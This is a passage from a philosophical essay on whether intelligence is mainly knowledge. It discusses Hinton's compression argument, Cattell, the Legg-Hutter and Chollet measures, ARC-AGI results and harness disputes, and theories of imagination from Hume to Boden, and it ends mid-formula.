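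People can't do this, because no two brains have the same connections. A teacher has to put what she knows into words, and the student has to turn those words into something useful. Hinton contrasted these two ways of passing on knowledge in On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. Shieber estimates that a word carries five bits, so a twenty-word sentence carries about 100 bits. A trillion connection strengths, even at one bit each, carry as much as ten billion such sentences.

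This shows that a model can come to know more than a person, but not why it would also become more intelligent. Hinton's explanation depends on how few connections a model has relative to its experience. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and that a human life lasts about two billion seconds, which gives 50,000 connections for each second of life. A large language model has around a trillion connections and thousands of times more experience than a person. The brain therefore has to learn as much as it can from each experience, while the model has to fit a vast amount of experience into relatively few connections.

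To save space, the model must find what different things have in common. In Sana's podcast interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton gives his favourite example, the question of why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. GPT-4 could answer it, though most people can't. A compost heap makes heat faster as it gets hotter, and a bomb produces neutrons faster as it has more of them. To a first approximation, both follow the rule d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, where *x* is the amount of heat or neutrons and *k* is a constant that sets how quickly it grows. A model that has learned the rule needs to store only the differences between the two cases. Hinton believes that GPT-4 compresses its knowledge this way. He expects that models have found many analogies that people have not yet noticed, and he thinks that creativity comes from seeing such analogies. Hg's *How will AI change the world?* reports the same argument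 from a later talk.

This is probably the best case for the knowledge view, because it explains how having more to learn could itself produce something like insight. The experiments by Morris and colleagues support the first part of the argument, since their models began to generalise when they ran out of room to memorise. But the models might have done this by finding quite shallow regularities in the text. GPT-4's answer is weak evidence for anything deeper, because chain reactions are a standard topic and other writers may have compared them with heat that feeds on itself. A correct answer also doesn't show that GPT-4 had stored the two things together before it was asked.

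Hinton has another argument against the idea that a model can only repeat what its teachers knew. He once trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after making half of the labels in its training data wrong, and the network still had an error rate of five per cent or less. If the wrong labels for each digit are spread evenly over the other nine, the right label is still nine times as common as any wrong one. A learner can therefore become much more reliable than its sources if their mistakes are scattered, but it will probably learn a mistake that they all make.

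A model might also contain a useful analogy and never use it. The question about the compost heap names the two things to compare, but Swanson had to find them himself, as would any scientist with a puzzling result. Goedecke, in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, suggests that current models may fail at discoveries they are capable of making because they underrate their own abilities. He expects that training them to be more confident would make them more intelligent by default. This is one blogger's conjecture, but if he is right, two models with the same knowledge could differ a good deal in what they achieve because one attempts harder problems than the other.

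Supporters of the knowledge view can reply that knowledge must be quickly recalled as well as plentiful, and that an analogy is poorly recalled if it never comes to mind when it would help. But recall needs a cue, and in Hinton's example the person asking the question provides it.

### Learning from contradictions

Hinton's newest argument, which he made to an audience in New York, is that language models could become hugely smarter without a lot more data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). The Singju Post gives his reasoning more fully. A model starts with some beliefs and reasons from them to a conclusion. If it does not believe the conclusion, it must accept it after all, give up one of the premises, or change the way it reasons, so each contradiction gives it something to learn from.

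Hinton compares this with the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The early version learned to copy experts' moves, and he thinks copying alone would never have made it much better than they were. It then played against itself and produced its own examples of good and bad moves. He suspects Google's Gemini models are already beginning to learn from their own reasoning in a similar way, though he offers no measurements. There is also some doubt about how closely models' reasoning matches their written steps. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science of this "far from settled".

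The comparison with Go has a weak point, because the rules of Go decide who has won, while a contradiction shows only that some belief is wrong, not which one. Suppose a model believes that no mammal lays eggs, that the platypus is a mammal, and that the platypus lays eggs. It can restore consistency by dropping any one of these beliefs, but if it drops the third, it will be consistent but wrong. To choose well, it has to know how much to trust each belief, which is part of judgement. Hinton's argument is most convincing in mathematics, where a model can propose conjectures and test them without observing the world. A model that has two incompatible dates for a battle may need to consult an archive, which means using new data.

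It is also doubtful whether the argument still supports the knowledge view. Suppose one of two identical models spends a year finding and correcting contradictions among its beliefs, while the other is left idle. If Hinton is right, the first will be much more intelligent at the end of the year, although neither has received any new facts from outside. A supporter of the knowledge view can still say that the two models differ in knowledge, because the first will also know more and its knowledge will be in better order. But they started with the same knowledge, and the first pulled ahead because it reasoned about what it knew and was right often enough about which beliefs to give up.

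## Can intelligence be measured apart from knowledge?

Two people can know the same things and still differ in how well they handle a problem that neither has met before. In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell first distinguished fluid intelligence, which such problems require, from crystallised intelligence, which comes from learning. If the two are separate, a good test of fluid intelligence would measure people's intelligence regardless of what they know. AI researchers have tried to build a similar test for machines.

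### Fluid and crystallised intelligence in people

Psychologists usually test crystallised intelligence with questions about vocabulary and general knowledge, and they often test fluid intelligence with matrix puzzles. A typical puzzle is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. The number of dots might grow by one from left to right while an arrow makes a quarter turn from each row to the next, and the person has to pick the figure that continues both patterns. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, describe fluid abilities as those that depend only minimally on prior knowledge.

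People who do well on tests of crystallised intelligence, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on tests of fluid intelligence, such as matrix puzzles. The correlation varies with the tests and the people, but it is often around 0.5. At that level, someone one standard deviation above average in vocabulary will typically be half a standard deviation above average on matrices. Cattell later explained the link by supposing that people invest their fluid intelligence in learning, so that those with more of it gain more knowledge from the same schooling. But fluid intelligence declines over adult life, while crystallised intelligence keeps growing for decades. A retired teacher may know many more words than she did at twenty-five and yet take longer to solve a matrix puzzle, which would be hard to explain if both tests measured one ability.

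Another psychologist, Phillip Ackerman, argues that adult intelligence is largely knowledge. Psychologists designed the early intelligence tests mainly for schoolchildren, who have mostly studied the same things, whereas adults have studied different things. A general test hardly measures a surgeon's knowledge of surgery or a mechanic's knowledge of engines, because questions on a subject would be unfair to the many people who have never studied it. Ackerman called this knowledge the "dark matter" of adult intelligence. When he tested educated adults on a wide range of subjects, the middle-aged knew more than the young about many of them. A test that relied on matrix puzzles would therefore underrate a surgeon of fifty-five, who is probably better at surgery than she was at thirty. This supports the knowledge view as an account of what adults can do, though the surgeon needed fluid intelligence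 to learn surgery.

Fluid tests also seem to depend more on learning than their designers hoped. James Flynn reported in 1987 that young Dutch men tested in 1982 scored the equivalent of about 20 IQ points higher on the army's matrix test than those tested in 1952. That rise is much too fast to be genetic. Something in their schooling or daily lives had probably taught the later group to handle such puzzles, and few people would conclude that they were so much more intelligent than their fathers.

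The human findings are also hard to apply to machines. Reasoning ability in people correlates strongly with working memory, and some psychologists have tied intelligence to how fast people process information. Pothos and Widdows point out that machines already exceed people in essentially all such characteristics. Machines would have had fluid intelligence long ago if it were only fast processing with a large working memory.

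### Averaging over every environment

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that applies to any agent, human or not. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as follows:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from everything it has done and observed so far.
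- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. Chess against a particular opponent is an example.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward is never more than 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ.
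- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence, the sum over all environments.

The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so an environment that needs a 20-bit program counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10 bits. Suppose there were only two environments, one of 3 bits and one of 5. An agent that earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119. An agent that earns 0.5 and 1.0 scores 0.5/8 + 1.0/32, or about 0.094. The first agent counts as more intelligent, although the second earns a perfect score in the more complex environment.

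Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score for a real agent, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. The ranking of agents can also change with the programming language used to measure program length. The score excludes the amount of computation an agent uses, so an agent that takes a century over each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves in a second.

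Legg and Hutter also left out where the agent's success comes from. An agent with built-in knowledge of every simple environment would score highly without learning anything. It could even be a lookup table like Block's. If there are only finitely many possible actions and observations, a large enough finite table could score arbitrarily close to the maximum, because complex environments and very late rewards contribute little. Legg and Hutter could accept this, since they set out to measure what an agent achieves. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine also concerns only achievement.

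### Dividing by knowledge

The AI researcher François Chollet took almost the opposite approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is not intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with more training data or more built-in knowledge. Imagine two people who reach the same standard at chess, one after 200 games and the other after 20,000. They are equally skilled, but the first needed a hundredth of the experience. Chollet defines intelligence as this efficiency in acquiring skill. Without the weights and averages in his full formula, it is roughly a ratio:

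intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the system must go beyond what it has already encountered to do the task. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Chollet averages the ratio over a chosen range of tasks and gives credit for the skill the system reaches. A program that stores 20,000 answers and is then given similar questions scores badly, because it has had a lot of experience and has little left to work out.

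Chollet also defined these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly for a real system. He left out the computing resources a system uses, though he suggested that a fuller measure might include them. Knowledge is in the denominator of his measure, which is a bigger problem for anyone trying to settle whether intelligence is mainly knowledge. Of two systems that reach the same skill, the one that began with less knowledge always counts as more intelligent. This rules out the knowledge view by definition, as would comparing only systems with the same knowledge. A supporter of the knowledge view could fairly reply that a doctor with thirty years' experience thinks better about medicine than a gifted student, even if the student learns faster.

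### A puzzle with little to remember

As a practical substitute for his formula, Chollet made a collection of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In one of the published puzzles, the first grids have green cells on a black background, and in the second grids some of the black cells have turned yellow. The cells that change are the ones inside a closed green outline, and an outline with a gap stays empty. Many black cells next to green ones stay black, so being next to a green cell is not enough to turn a cell yellow. The solver also has to notice that green cells that touch only at their corners still close off the space between them. The solver is then given a new grid with more shapes and must get every cell right.

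The puzzle needs only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting and the difference between inside and outside, which nearly everyone has from childhood. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering one answer does not solve the next. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, also keeps some puzzles unpublished. Some knowledge still helps, as in Good's randomised chess, because a solver who has learned to look first for symmetry or enclosed spaces has an advantage.

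ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles in the same format. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover by trial what their actions do and what the goal is. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence" and the third as a test of adapting to unfamiliar surroundings.

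### How the scores rose

AI systems went from almost no success to almost complete success on ARC-AGI-2 in about sixteen months, and on ARC-AGI-3 in about six. The latest figures below are from ARC Prize's *Results* list, which runs to late November 2026.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 3.0% | Released version of o3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Contest winner | 24% | Private puzzles, $0.20 per task |
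| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 95.0% | General-purpose model |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 95.8% | General-purpose model |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% | Best score at launch |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.78% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
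| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Probably the Provider Adapter |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can carry over from one move to the next. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and condenses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports both results. The November figure probably comes from the adapter, because the same list gives GPT-6 Astra 99.95 per cent, close to its adapter score.

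OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, but omits its best score with the standard harness, 62.7 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to none, 34 points above its best score with the standard harness.

But the title goes too far, because the same kind of harness helps a weaker model much less. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers cannot use OpenAI's adapter. This is a good reason to compare companies on the standard harness. It is less clear that the standard harness is fairer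 for comparing models with people, who can remember things without writing them down. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's own rule, which allows general settings that every customer can use but forbids a harness made for the test.

ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, but this does not mean that each person solves them all. OpenAI estimates that the average person in ARC Prize's trials would have scored about 48 per cent.

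### New ability or bought skill?

With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure, because a system that tries everything until something works wastes many actions. Astra invented a compact shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do. In a separate trial, where it could write and run programs, it began tu93 with a program for finding its way through the maze, then added rules for combat and the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. If a person did all this in an unfamiliar game, we would credit them with fluid intelligence.

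But the action count begins only when the game starts, whereas Chollet's denominator also includes any relevant knowledge the model already has. Outsiders do not know how many similar games a developer used in training. A reader commented on The Algorithmic Bridge that companies always beat these tests by making large collections of similar puzzles to train on, but gave no evidence about Astra.

An earlier model provides better evidence. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, OpenAI trained a preview of o3 on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The preview then scored 75.7 per cent on unpublished puzzles, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. But the released version of o3 scored 3.0 per cent when ARC Prize tested it on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. This was a different model from the preview, so the drop overstates how poorly the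 skill carried over. Still, practice and search using a lot of computing had clearly helped with the first test. Other systems also made little progress on ARC-AGI-2 at first. Claude Opus 4 came top in a June 2025 comparison by ARC Prize with 8.6 per cent, at $1.93 per task. Much of the later progress that year came from what ARC Prize calls refinement loops, in which a program repeatedly proposes an answer, gets feedback and tries again.

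Supplied knowledge can raise a score even faster. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a trial in which an agent built on GPT-5.6 played the public games and wrote manuals for them. With these manuals, the smaller model Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42, just above the human baseline of 95.4 that Bedi uses. It had scored 37.33 without them, according to Agno, the software company that ran the trial. Gemini's score rose because it had instructions for the games, not because it had become two and a half times more intelligent.

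The strongest evidence that training can raise a test score without a matching rise in general ability is the gap between results on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 and 7.78 per cent in July. The low score puzzled OpenAI, because the model had already solved open problems in mathematics. GPT-5.6's result with better settings shows that the standard harness explains only some of its low score. People who score high on one test of fluid intelligence tend to score high on another. These models did not, so their high scores on ARC-AGI-2 were not good evidence of a general ability to handle new problems.

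Both readings could be partly true of Astra. Practice on thousands of invented games might teach a model to explore, guess at the rules and test its guesses, which could then help it with games unlike those it practised on. The skill would come from the developer's training, but it would still be a general way of handling new problems. Chollet would still count the practice against the model's intelligence, though someone who only wants to know what machines can do has no need to.

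A model's first score on a new kind of test is more informative than its last, because developers have not yet had time to prepare for it. The models of early 2026 did very badly on ARC-AGI-3. Two months after its launch, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Six months after the launch, Astra did far better, and ARC Prize called its performance a step change but declined to call it artificial general intelligence. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation next, and a high first score on one of those would be much harder to attribute to practice.

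### Capability without intelligence

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue, against Hinton, that capability, the ability to do something, is not the same as intelligence, even when it is impressive. A calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic, but it cannot see an analogy between two of its methods or adapt one of them to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician may be poor at arithmetic, but she is intelligent because she does "more with less", explaining many things with a few basic ideas. The inverse square law, for example, applies to gravity, electric charge and sound. Krakauer and colleagues think that language models have at best shown capability, and that training them to do well on endless tests gives little reason to expect more.

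Krakauer and colleagues also wrote that people can pass on a compact idea in a few words. In an experiment they described, monkeys and people learned associations between symbols that depended on a hidden context. Both could learn the context by trial and error, and their brain cells came to represent it in a similar way. But people could form the same representation within minutes when someone explained the task. The researchers wrote that nobody had yet shown this effect of instruction in a language model.

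Astra's results came a year later. Its short notes and few actions look like doing more with less, but its running costs do not. ARC Prize spent nearly $19,000 on the run that scored 99.9 per cent, while it puts the electricity equivalent of a human brain's work at less than a tenth of a cent per game. Gemini 3.7 Flash learned from written instructions when it used the manuals, but this shows only that its play improved. Krakauer and colleagues would want evidence that the model had formed a compact idea it could use elsewhere.

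Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence requires motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. They do not require efficient use of resources, and the intelligent agent they imagine has practically unlimited computing power and energy. They warn against building human peculiarities into the definition, and hold that an uncaring algorithm could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively. They are not replying to Krakauer and colleagues, but if they are right, a machine can be intelligent even if it wastes resources.

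It is also unclear which resources to count when measuring efficiency. A language model uses far more text and energy than a person, but on Hinton's figures it has about a hundredth as many connections as a brain. A child also starts with a brain that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to shape. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that language models have had no such selection for efficiency, but this difference makes it harder to say what resources a person's quick learning required.

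Capability might be enough for Good's purposes, since his definition does not exclude a machine that learns inefficiently. But efficiency matters in some intellectual activities. A machine can play a million practice games in a day, while a trial of a new drug may take years and cost a fortune. A machine that needed thousands of trials to learn what a good researcher learns from three would therefore not surpass her at medical research.

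## Is imagination more than recombining what is already known?

A medical researcher who can afford only three trials needs the imagination to think of good ones. On the knowledge view, imagination is only recombining what one knows, as Swanson did when he connected fish oil with Raynaud's disease. Critics reply that the greatest scientific ideas did not come from known facts at all, and some doubt that machines will have such ideas.

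### Picturing, supposing and inventing

People use "imagination" for at least three abilities. One is picturing, as when someone calls an absent friend's face to mind. Another is supposing, or reasoning about how things would go if they were different, as when a driver asks herself what would happen if the lorry in front braked. A third is inventing a hypothesis, as when a doctor first proposes that living things too small to see cause fevers.

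Forming mental images is probably the kind of imagination that matters least to superior intelligence. Perhaps a few percent of people have aphantasia and form no mental images, including Ed Catmull, a pioneer of computer graphics who became president of Pixar. In *Don't Forget Imagination!*, Vityaev and Mantsivoda (2025) also set mental images aside. They want AI researchers to study the imagination that provides a consistent set of concepts and causes within which a person can reason. They hold that nobody can imagine contradictory things at once, just as nobody can see an ambiguous drawing as both a young girl and an old woman at the same moment. This goes too far, because a mathematician who proves a theorem by contradiction may reason for pages from an assumption that turns out to be inconsistent.

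Supposing is more important, because planning depends on it. Yuan and Chua (2026) argue in *Situation Perception* that a superintelligence must be able to simulate possible worlds and act on the results. They distinguish predicting what a system will observe from predicting what will happen if it intervenes. For instance, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. They think current language models lack a stable simulation of this kind, though they report no experiments. One test they describe is an unfamiliar game whose rules the player has to infer, and GPT-6 Astra has since done well at such games in ARC-AGI-3.

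Inventing is the kind of imagination that bears most directly on whether knowledge is enough. Supposing works out what follows from an idea that someone has already had. Good's intelligence explosion also requires machines that can invent new designs, because predicting how one design would perform does not produce the next.

### The golden mountain

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the classic case for recombination in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He wrote that the mind can only combine, rearrange, enlarge or reduce the materials that experience provides, even though thought seems to have no limits. To imagine a golden mountain, we join two ideas we already have, gold and mountain. He thought that even the idea of God comes from increasing without limit the goodness and wisdom we find in our own minds.

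Hume argued that whenever we take a complicated idea apart, we find simple ideas copied from something we have felt or perceived, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to produce a counterexample. He also observed that people who lack a sense lack the ideas that go with it, so a man blind from birth has no notion of colour.

Hume offered a counterexample to his own rule. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue except one. If someone lays out the other shades from darkest to lightest, he will notice a gap, and Hume thought he could form the idea of the missing shade. Hume dismissed the case as too unusual to change his general rule. It does little harm to the view that imagination recombines what is already known, since the man works out the missing shade from its neighbours. A computer that stores shades as numbers could do something similar by putting 190 between 180 and 200. It could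 then mix the right paint, though it might have no experience of what the shade looks like.

A more serious problem is that the four operations are so broad that it is hard to think of an idea they could not produce. If we can get from a kind neighbour to an infinitely good God by augmenting, we can presumably get from a curved tabletop to curved space in the same way. Hume's claim may therefore be true of every theory in physics without explaining how anyone arrived at them.

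The number of combinations also grows very quickly. Someone with 1,000 simple ideas can choose five of them in more than eight trillion ways, and nearly all the results will be useless. An account of imagination has to explain how people find the few that are worth having.

### Trying ideas and keeping the good ones

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that people generate many ideas, test them, often in their heads, and keep those that work. He called this process blind variation and selective retention. His point was that nobody can know in advance whether a really new idea will work. He never claimed that the ideas had to be random, according to *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022). For Campbell, going beyond existing knowledge must involve "fumbling in the dark" (quoted in Cziko, 1995, *Without Miracles*).

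Cziko adds that a combination can have properties that none of its parts has. Sodium reacts violently with water and chlorine is a deadly gas, but together they make table salt. Recombining old things can therefore produce something new, though someone may have to try the combination to find out what it does.

Whether trial and error is practical depends on how much one learns from each failure. Cziko gives the example of a thief guessing the four-digit code of a stolen bank card. Each wrong guess rules out only one code, so he may have to try all 10,000. If the cash machine showed him which digits were correct, he would need at most ten tries, because he could enter 0000, then 1111 and so on, and note each correct digit. A partly correct idea can help a scientist in the same way, if she can tell which part is correct.

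Programs can work like this too. Around 1980 Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues used their program BACON to rediscover Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun, *D*, to the time it takes to orbit, *P*. BACON had two simple rules. If two quantities rose together, it divided one by the other, and if one rose while the other fell, it multiplied them. The table gives *D* and *P* relative to the Earth's values.

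| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*<sup>2</sup>/*P* | *D*<sup>3</sup>/*P*<sup>2</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun, *D*, and its orbital period, *P*, rise together, so BACON tries *D*/*P*. This falls as *D* rises, so BACON multiplies it by *D* to get *D*<sup>2</sup>/*P*. That rises as *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets *D*<sup>3</sup>/*P*<sup>2</sup>, which is the same for every planet. BACON varied its formulas and selected the one that worked, but its programmers had given it the right two columns of numbers, whereas Kepler had to decide for himself what to compare.

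Simonton has since tried to make Campbell's theory exact. He defines how creative an idea is, for the person who has it, as

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

Here *p* is the probability that the idea occurs to the person straight away, *u* is how useful it proves to be, and *v* is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. All three run from 0 to 1. If the doctor who thought of lead poisoning was right, *u* is 1. With *p* at 0.2 and *v* at 0.4, her idea scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.6, or 0.48. For a specialist in poisons, *p* might be 0.9 and *v* 0.8, and the same idea would score 0.1 × 1 × 0.2, or 0.02.

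This agrees with Good's remark that ideas requiring imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. But the formula defines creativity so that prior knowledge reduces it, much as Chollet's measure does with intelligence. The formula therefore cannot show that creative people need something besides knowledge, and a patient with lead poisoning would still be better off seeing the specialist.

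Many critics deny that people generate ideas blindly. Cold weather makes an engineer more likely to think of insulation, but it does not make a mutation for thicker fur more likely. In *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, Kronfeldner (2009) therefore argues that scientists' hypotheses are guided by the problem they are meant to solve. She agrees that scientists do not know beforehand whether a hypothesis is worthwhile, but thinks few people would dispute this. Gabora (2013) objects that new ideas change the standards people use to judge later ones. When Picasso was planning *Guernica*, each sketch affected what he wanted from the next, so he was not choosing the best from a set of sketches.

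Both objections count against the comparison with biological evolution, but they give no reason why a program could not propose ideas and reject most of them, because a program can also use what it knows to make better proposals and can revise its standards. Kronfeldner's objection slightly supports the knowledge view, since much of what guides an engineer towards insulation is knowledge.

### Guesses that do not follow from the facts

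The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that forming an explanation was a separate kind of reasoning, which he came to call abduction. In 1878 he explained the difference with a bag of beans.

- Deduction: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag, so these beans are white.
- Induction: these beans are from this bag, and they are white, so all the beans in the bag are probably white.
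- Abduction: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white, so perhaps they came from this bag.

Peirce held that only abduction introduces new ideas. He later described it as reasoning from a surprising fact, *C*: if *A* were true, *C* would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that *A* is true. As the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958, *A* already appears in the premises. The pattern therefore shows when a hypothesis deserves attention, but not how anyone thought of it. Peirce explained this by an instinct for guessing about nature, without which he believed people would hardly ever find the truth among so many possibilities. A supporter of the knowledge view could call this instinct built-in knowledge.

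In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson uses Peirce's distinction to argue against predictions of superintelligence. He says that older AI programs relied on deduction and that machine learning relies on induction, but that general intelligence needs abduction, which nobody knows how to program. He concludes that there is no good reason to expect a machine with general intelligence, though he does not claim that one is impossible.

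Larson moves too quickly from how a system learns to what it can do after it has learned. A language model does learn from text by something like induction, but the text contains many explanations that people have guessed at, and a model can learn to guess too. If asked why there are white beans on the table beside a bag of white beans, it may well suggest that someone spilled them, which is an easy kind of abduction. Larson could reply that a model will guess well only where people have made similar guesses before. This might be true, but Peirce's logic cannot show it, and finding out would require testing models on unfamiliar problems.

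Language models readily go beyond their evidence. AI researchers say that a model hallucinates when it states something false or unsupported. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, suggests that "imagination" might be a better word. In one example, a model has information that two countries were negotiating but not about how the talks ended, and it reports an agreement to cut tariffs by 15 per cent. In Campbell's terms, the model has produced a variation but failed to select.

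The philosopher Karl Popper went further than Peirce and denied that scientists derive theories from observations by any kind of inference. He thought they make conjectures and then try to refute them. He mocked the opposing view, that knowledge fills the mind through the senses, as the "bucket theory" of the mind.

The physicist David Deutsch defends Popper's view, and illustrated it in a 2012 essay with the year on a calendar. He had seen the year thousands of times and it had always begun with "19", yet he was not surprised when 2000 arrived. Someone who merely expected the future to resemble the past would have predicted another "19". Deutsch expected 2000 because he had an explanation of how calendars work.

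Deutsch's knowledge of how calendars work accounts for his prediction, as a supporter of the knowledge view will say, but it does not account for how people first explain things that nobody has explained to them. If Popper is right, no quantity of stored observations will produce such an explanation unless something also makes conjectures.

But this does not put machines at a disadvantage. If theories cannot be derived from data, people cannot derive them either, yet people have theories. Deutsch himself thinks that a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, including create explanations. In the 2012 essay he blamed the lack of progress on the fact that nobody understood how people create them.

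### The good student and the revolutionary

In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues from his own career that Einstein was not a scaled-up good student. Wolf had been an excellent student who could predict the exam questions, but when he began a doctorate, he was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher who could not invent anything that was not already in a book. Einstein, he argues, questioned what he had learned, as Copernicus had when he proposed that the Earth goes round the sun. Wolf thought that current AI methods were producing "very obedient students" instead.

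In a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, the thirty-seventh, that experts admired for its originality. Wolf calls it a straight-A student's answer to a question that the rules of Go had already set. He thinks inventing Go would have been comparable to Einstein's achievement, and he told Fortune (2025) that the equivalent in science is asking truly original questions.

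Wolf's experience is some evidence that people can know a great deal and have little originality. His historical examples are less helpful. Einstein did fail his first entrance exam for the university in Zurich, but he was sixteen, younger than the other candidates, and did very well in mathematics and physics. Copernicus knew that some ancient Greeks had believed in a moving Earth.

Einstein's theory also owed a lot to what he had learned. The accepted theory of electricity and magnetism gave light a fixed speed, which conflicted with the usual rule for adding speeds. Experimenters had also failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance thought to carry light. *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015) contrasts two responses to this failure. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald proposed that objects shrink as they move through the ether, while Einstein gave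 up the idea that time is the same for everyone. All three knew about the experiment, but they differed over which belief to abandon. A machine that learned from contradictions, as Hinton suggests, would also have to choose which belief to abandon.

In early 2025, before language models solved open problems in mathematics, Wolf also wrote that they had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. He had expected machines to produce elegant proofs and did not think these would amount to a revolution. But he blames this failure on the way companies train and test their models, and asks for ways to reward a model that challenges its own training data, so he presumably thinks that some machine could do it.

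### Changing the rules of geometry

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring what a set of rules allows, and changing the rules so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. All three appear in the history of non-Euclidean geometry.

One of Euclid's five postulates amounts to saying that, through any point not on a given line, there is exactly one line parallel to it. For about two thousand years mathematicians tried to prove this from the other four. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri assumed that it was false and looked for a contradiction. He explored the consequences and derived many strange theorems, for example that the angles of every triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. He never found a genuine contradiction, but he rejected the results because he thought they were repugnant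 to the nature of a straight line.

In the 1760s Johann Lambert combined this strange geometry with two other ideas. On a sphere of radius *r*, a triangle with angles *A*, *B* and *C*, in radians, has the area

*r*<sup>2</sup>(*A* + *B* + *C* − π)

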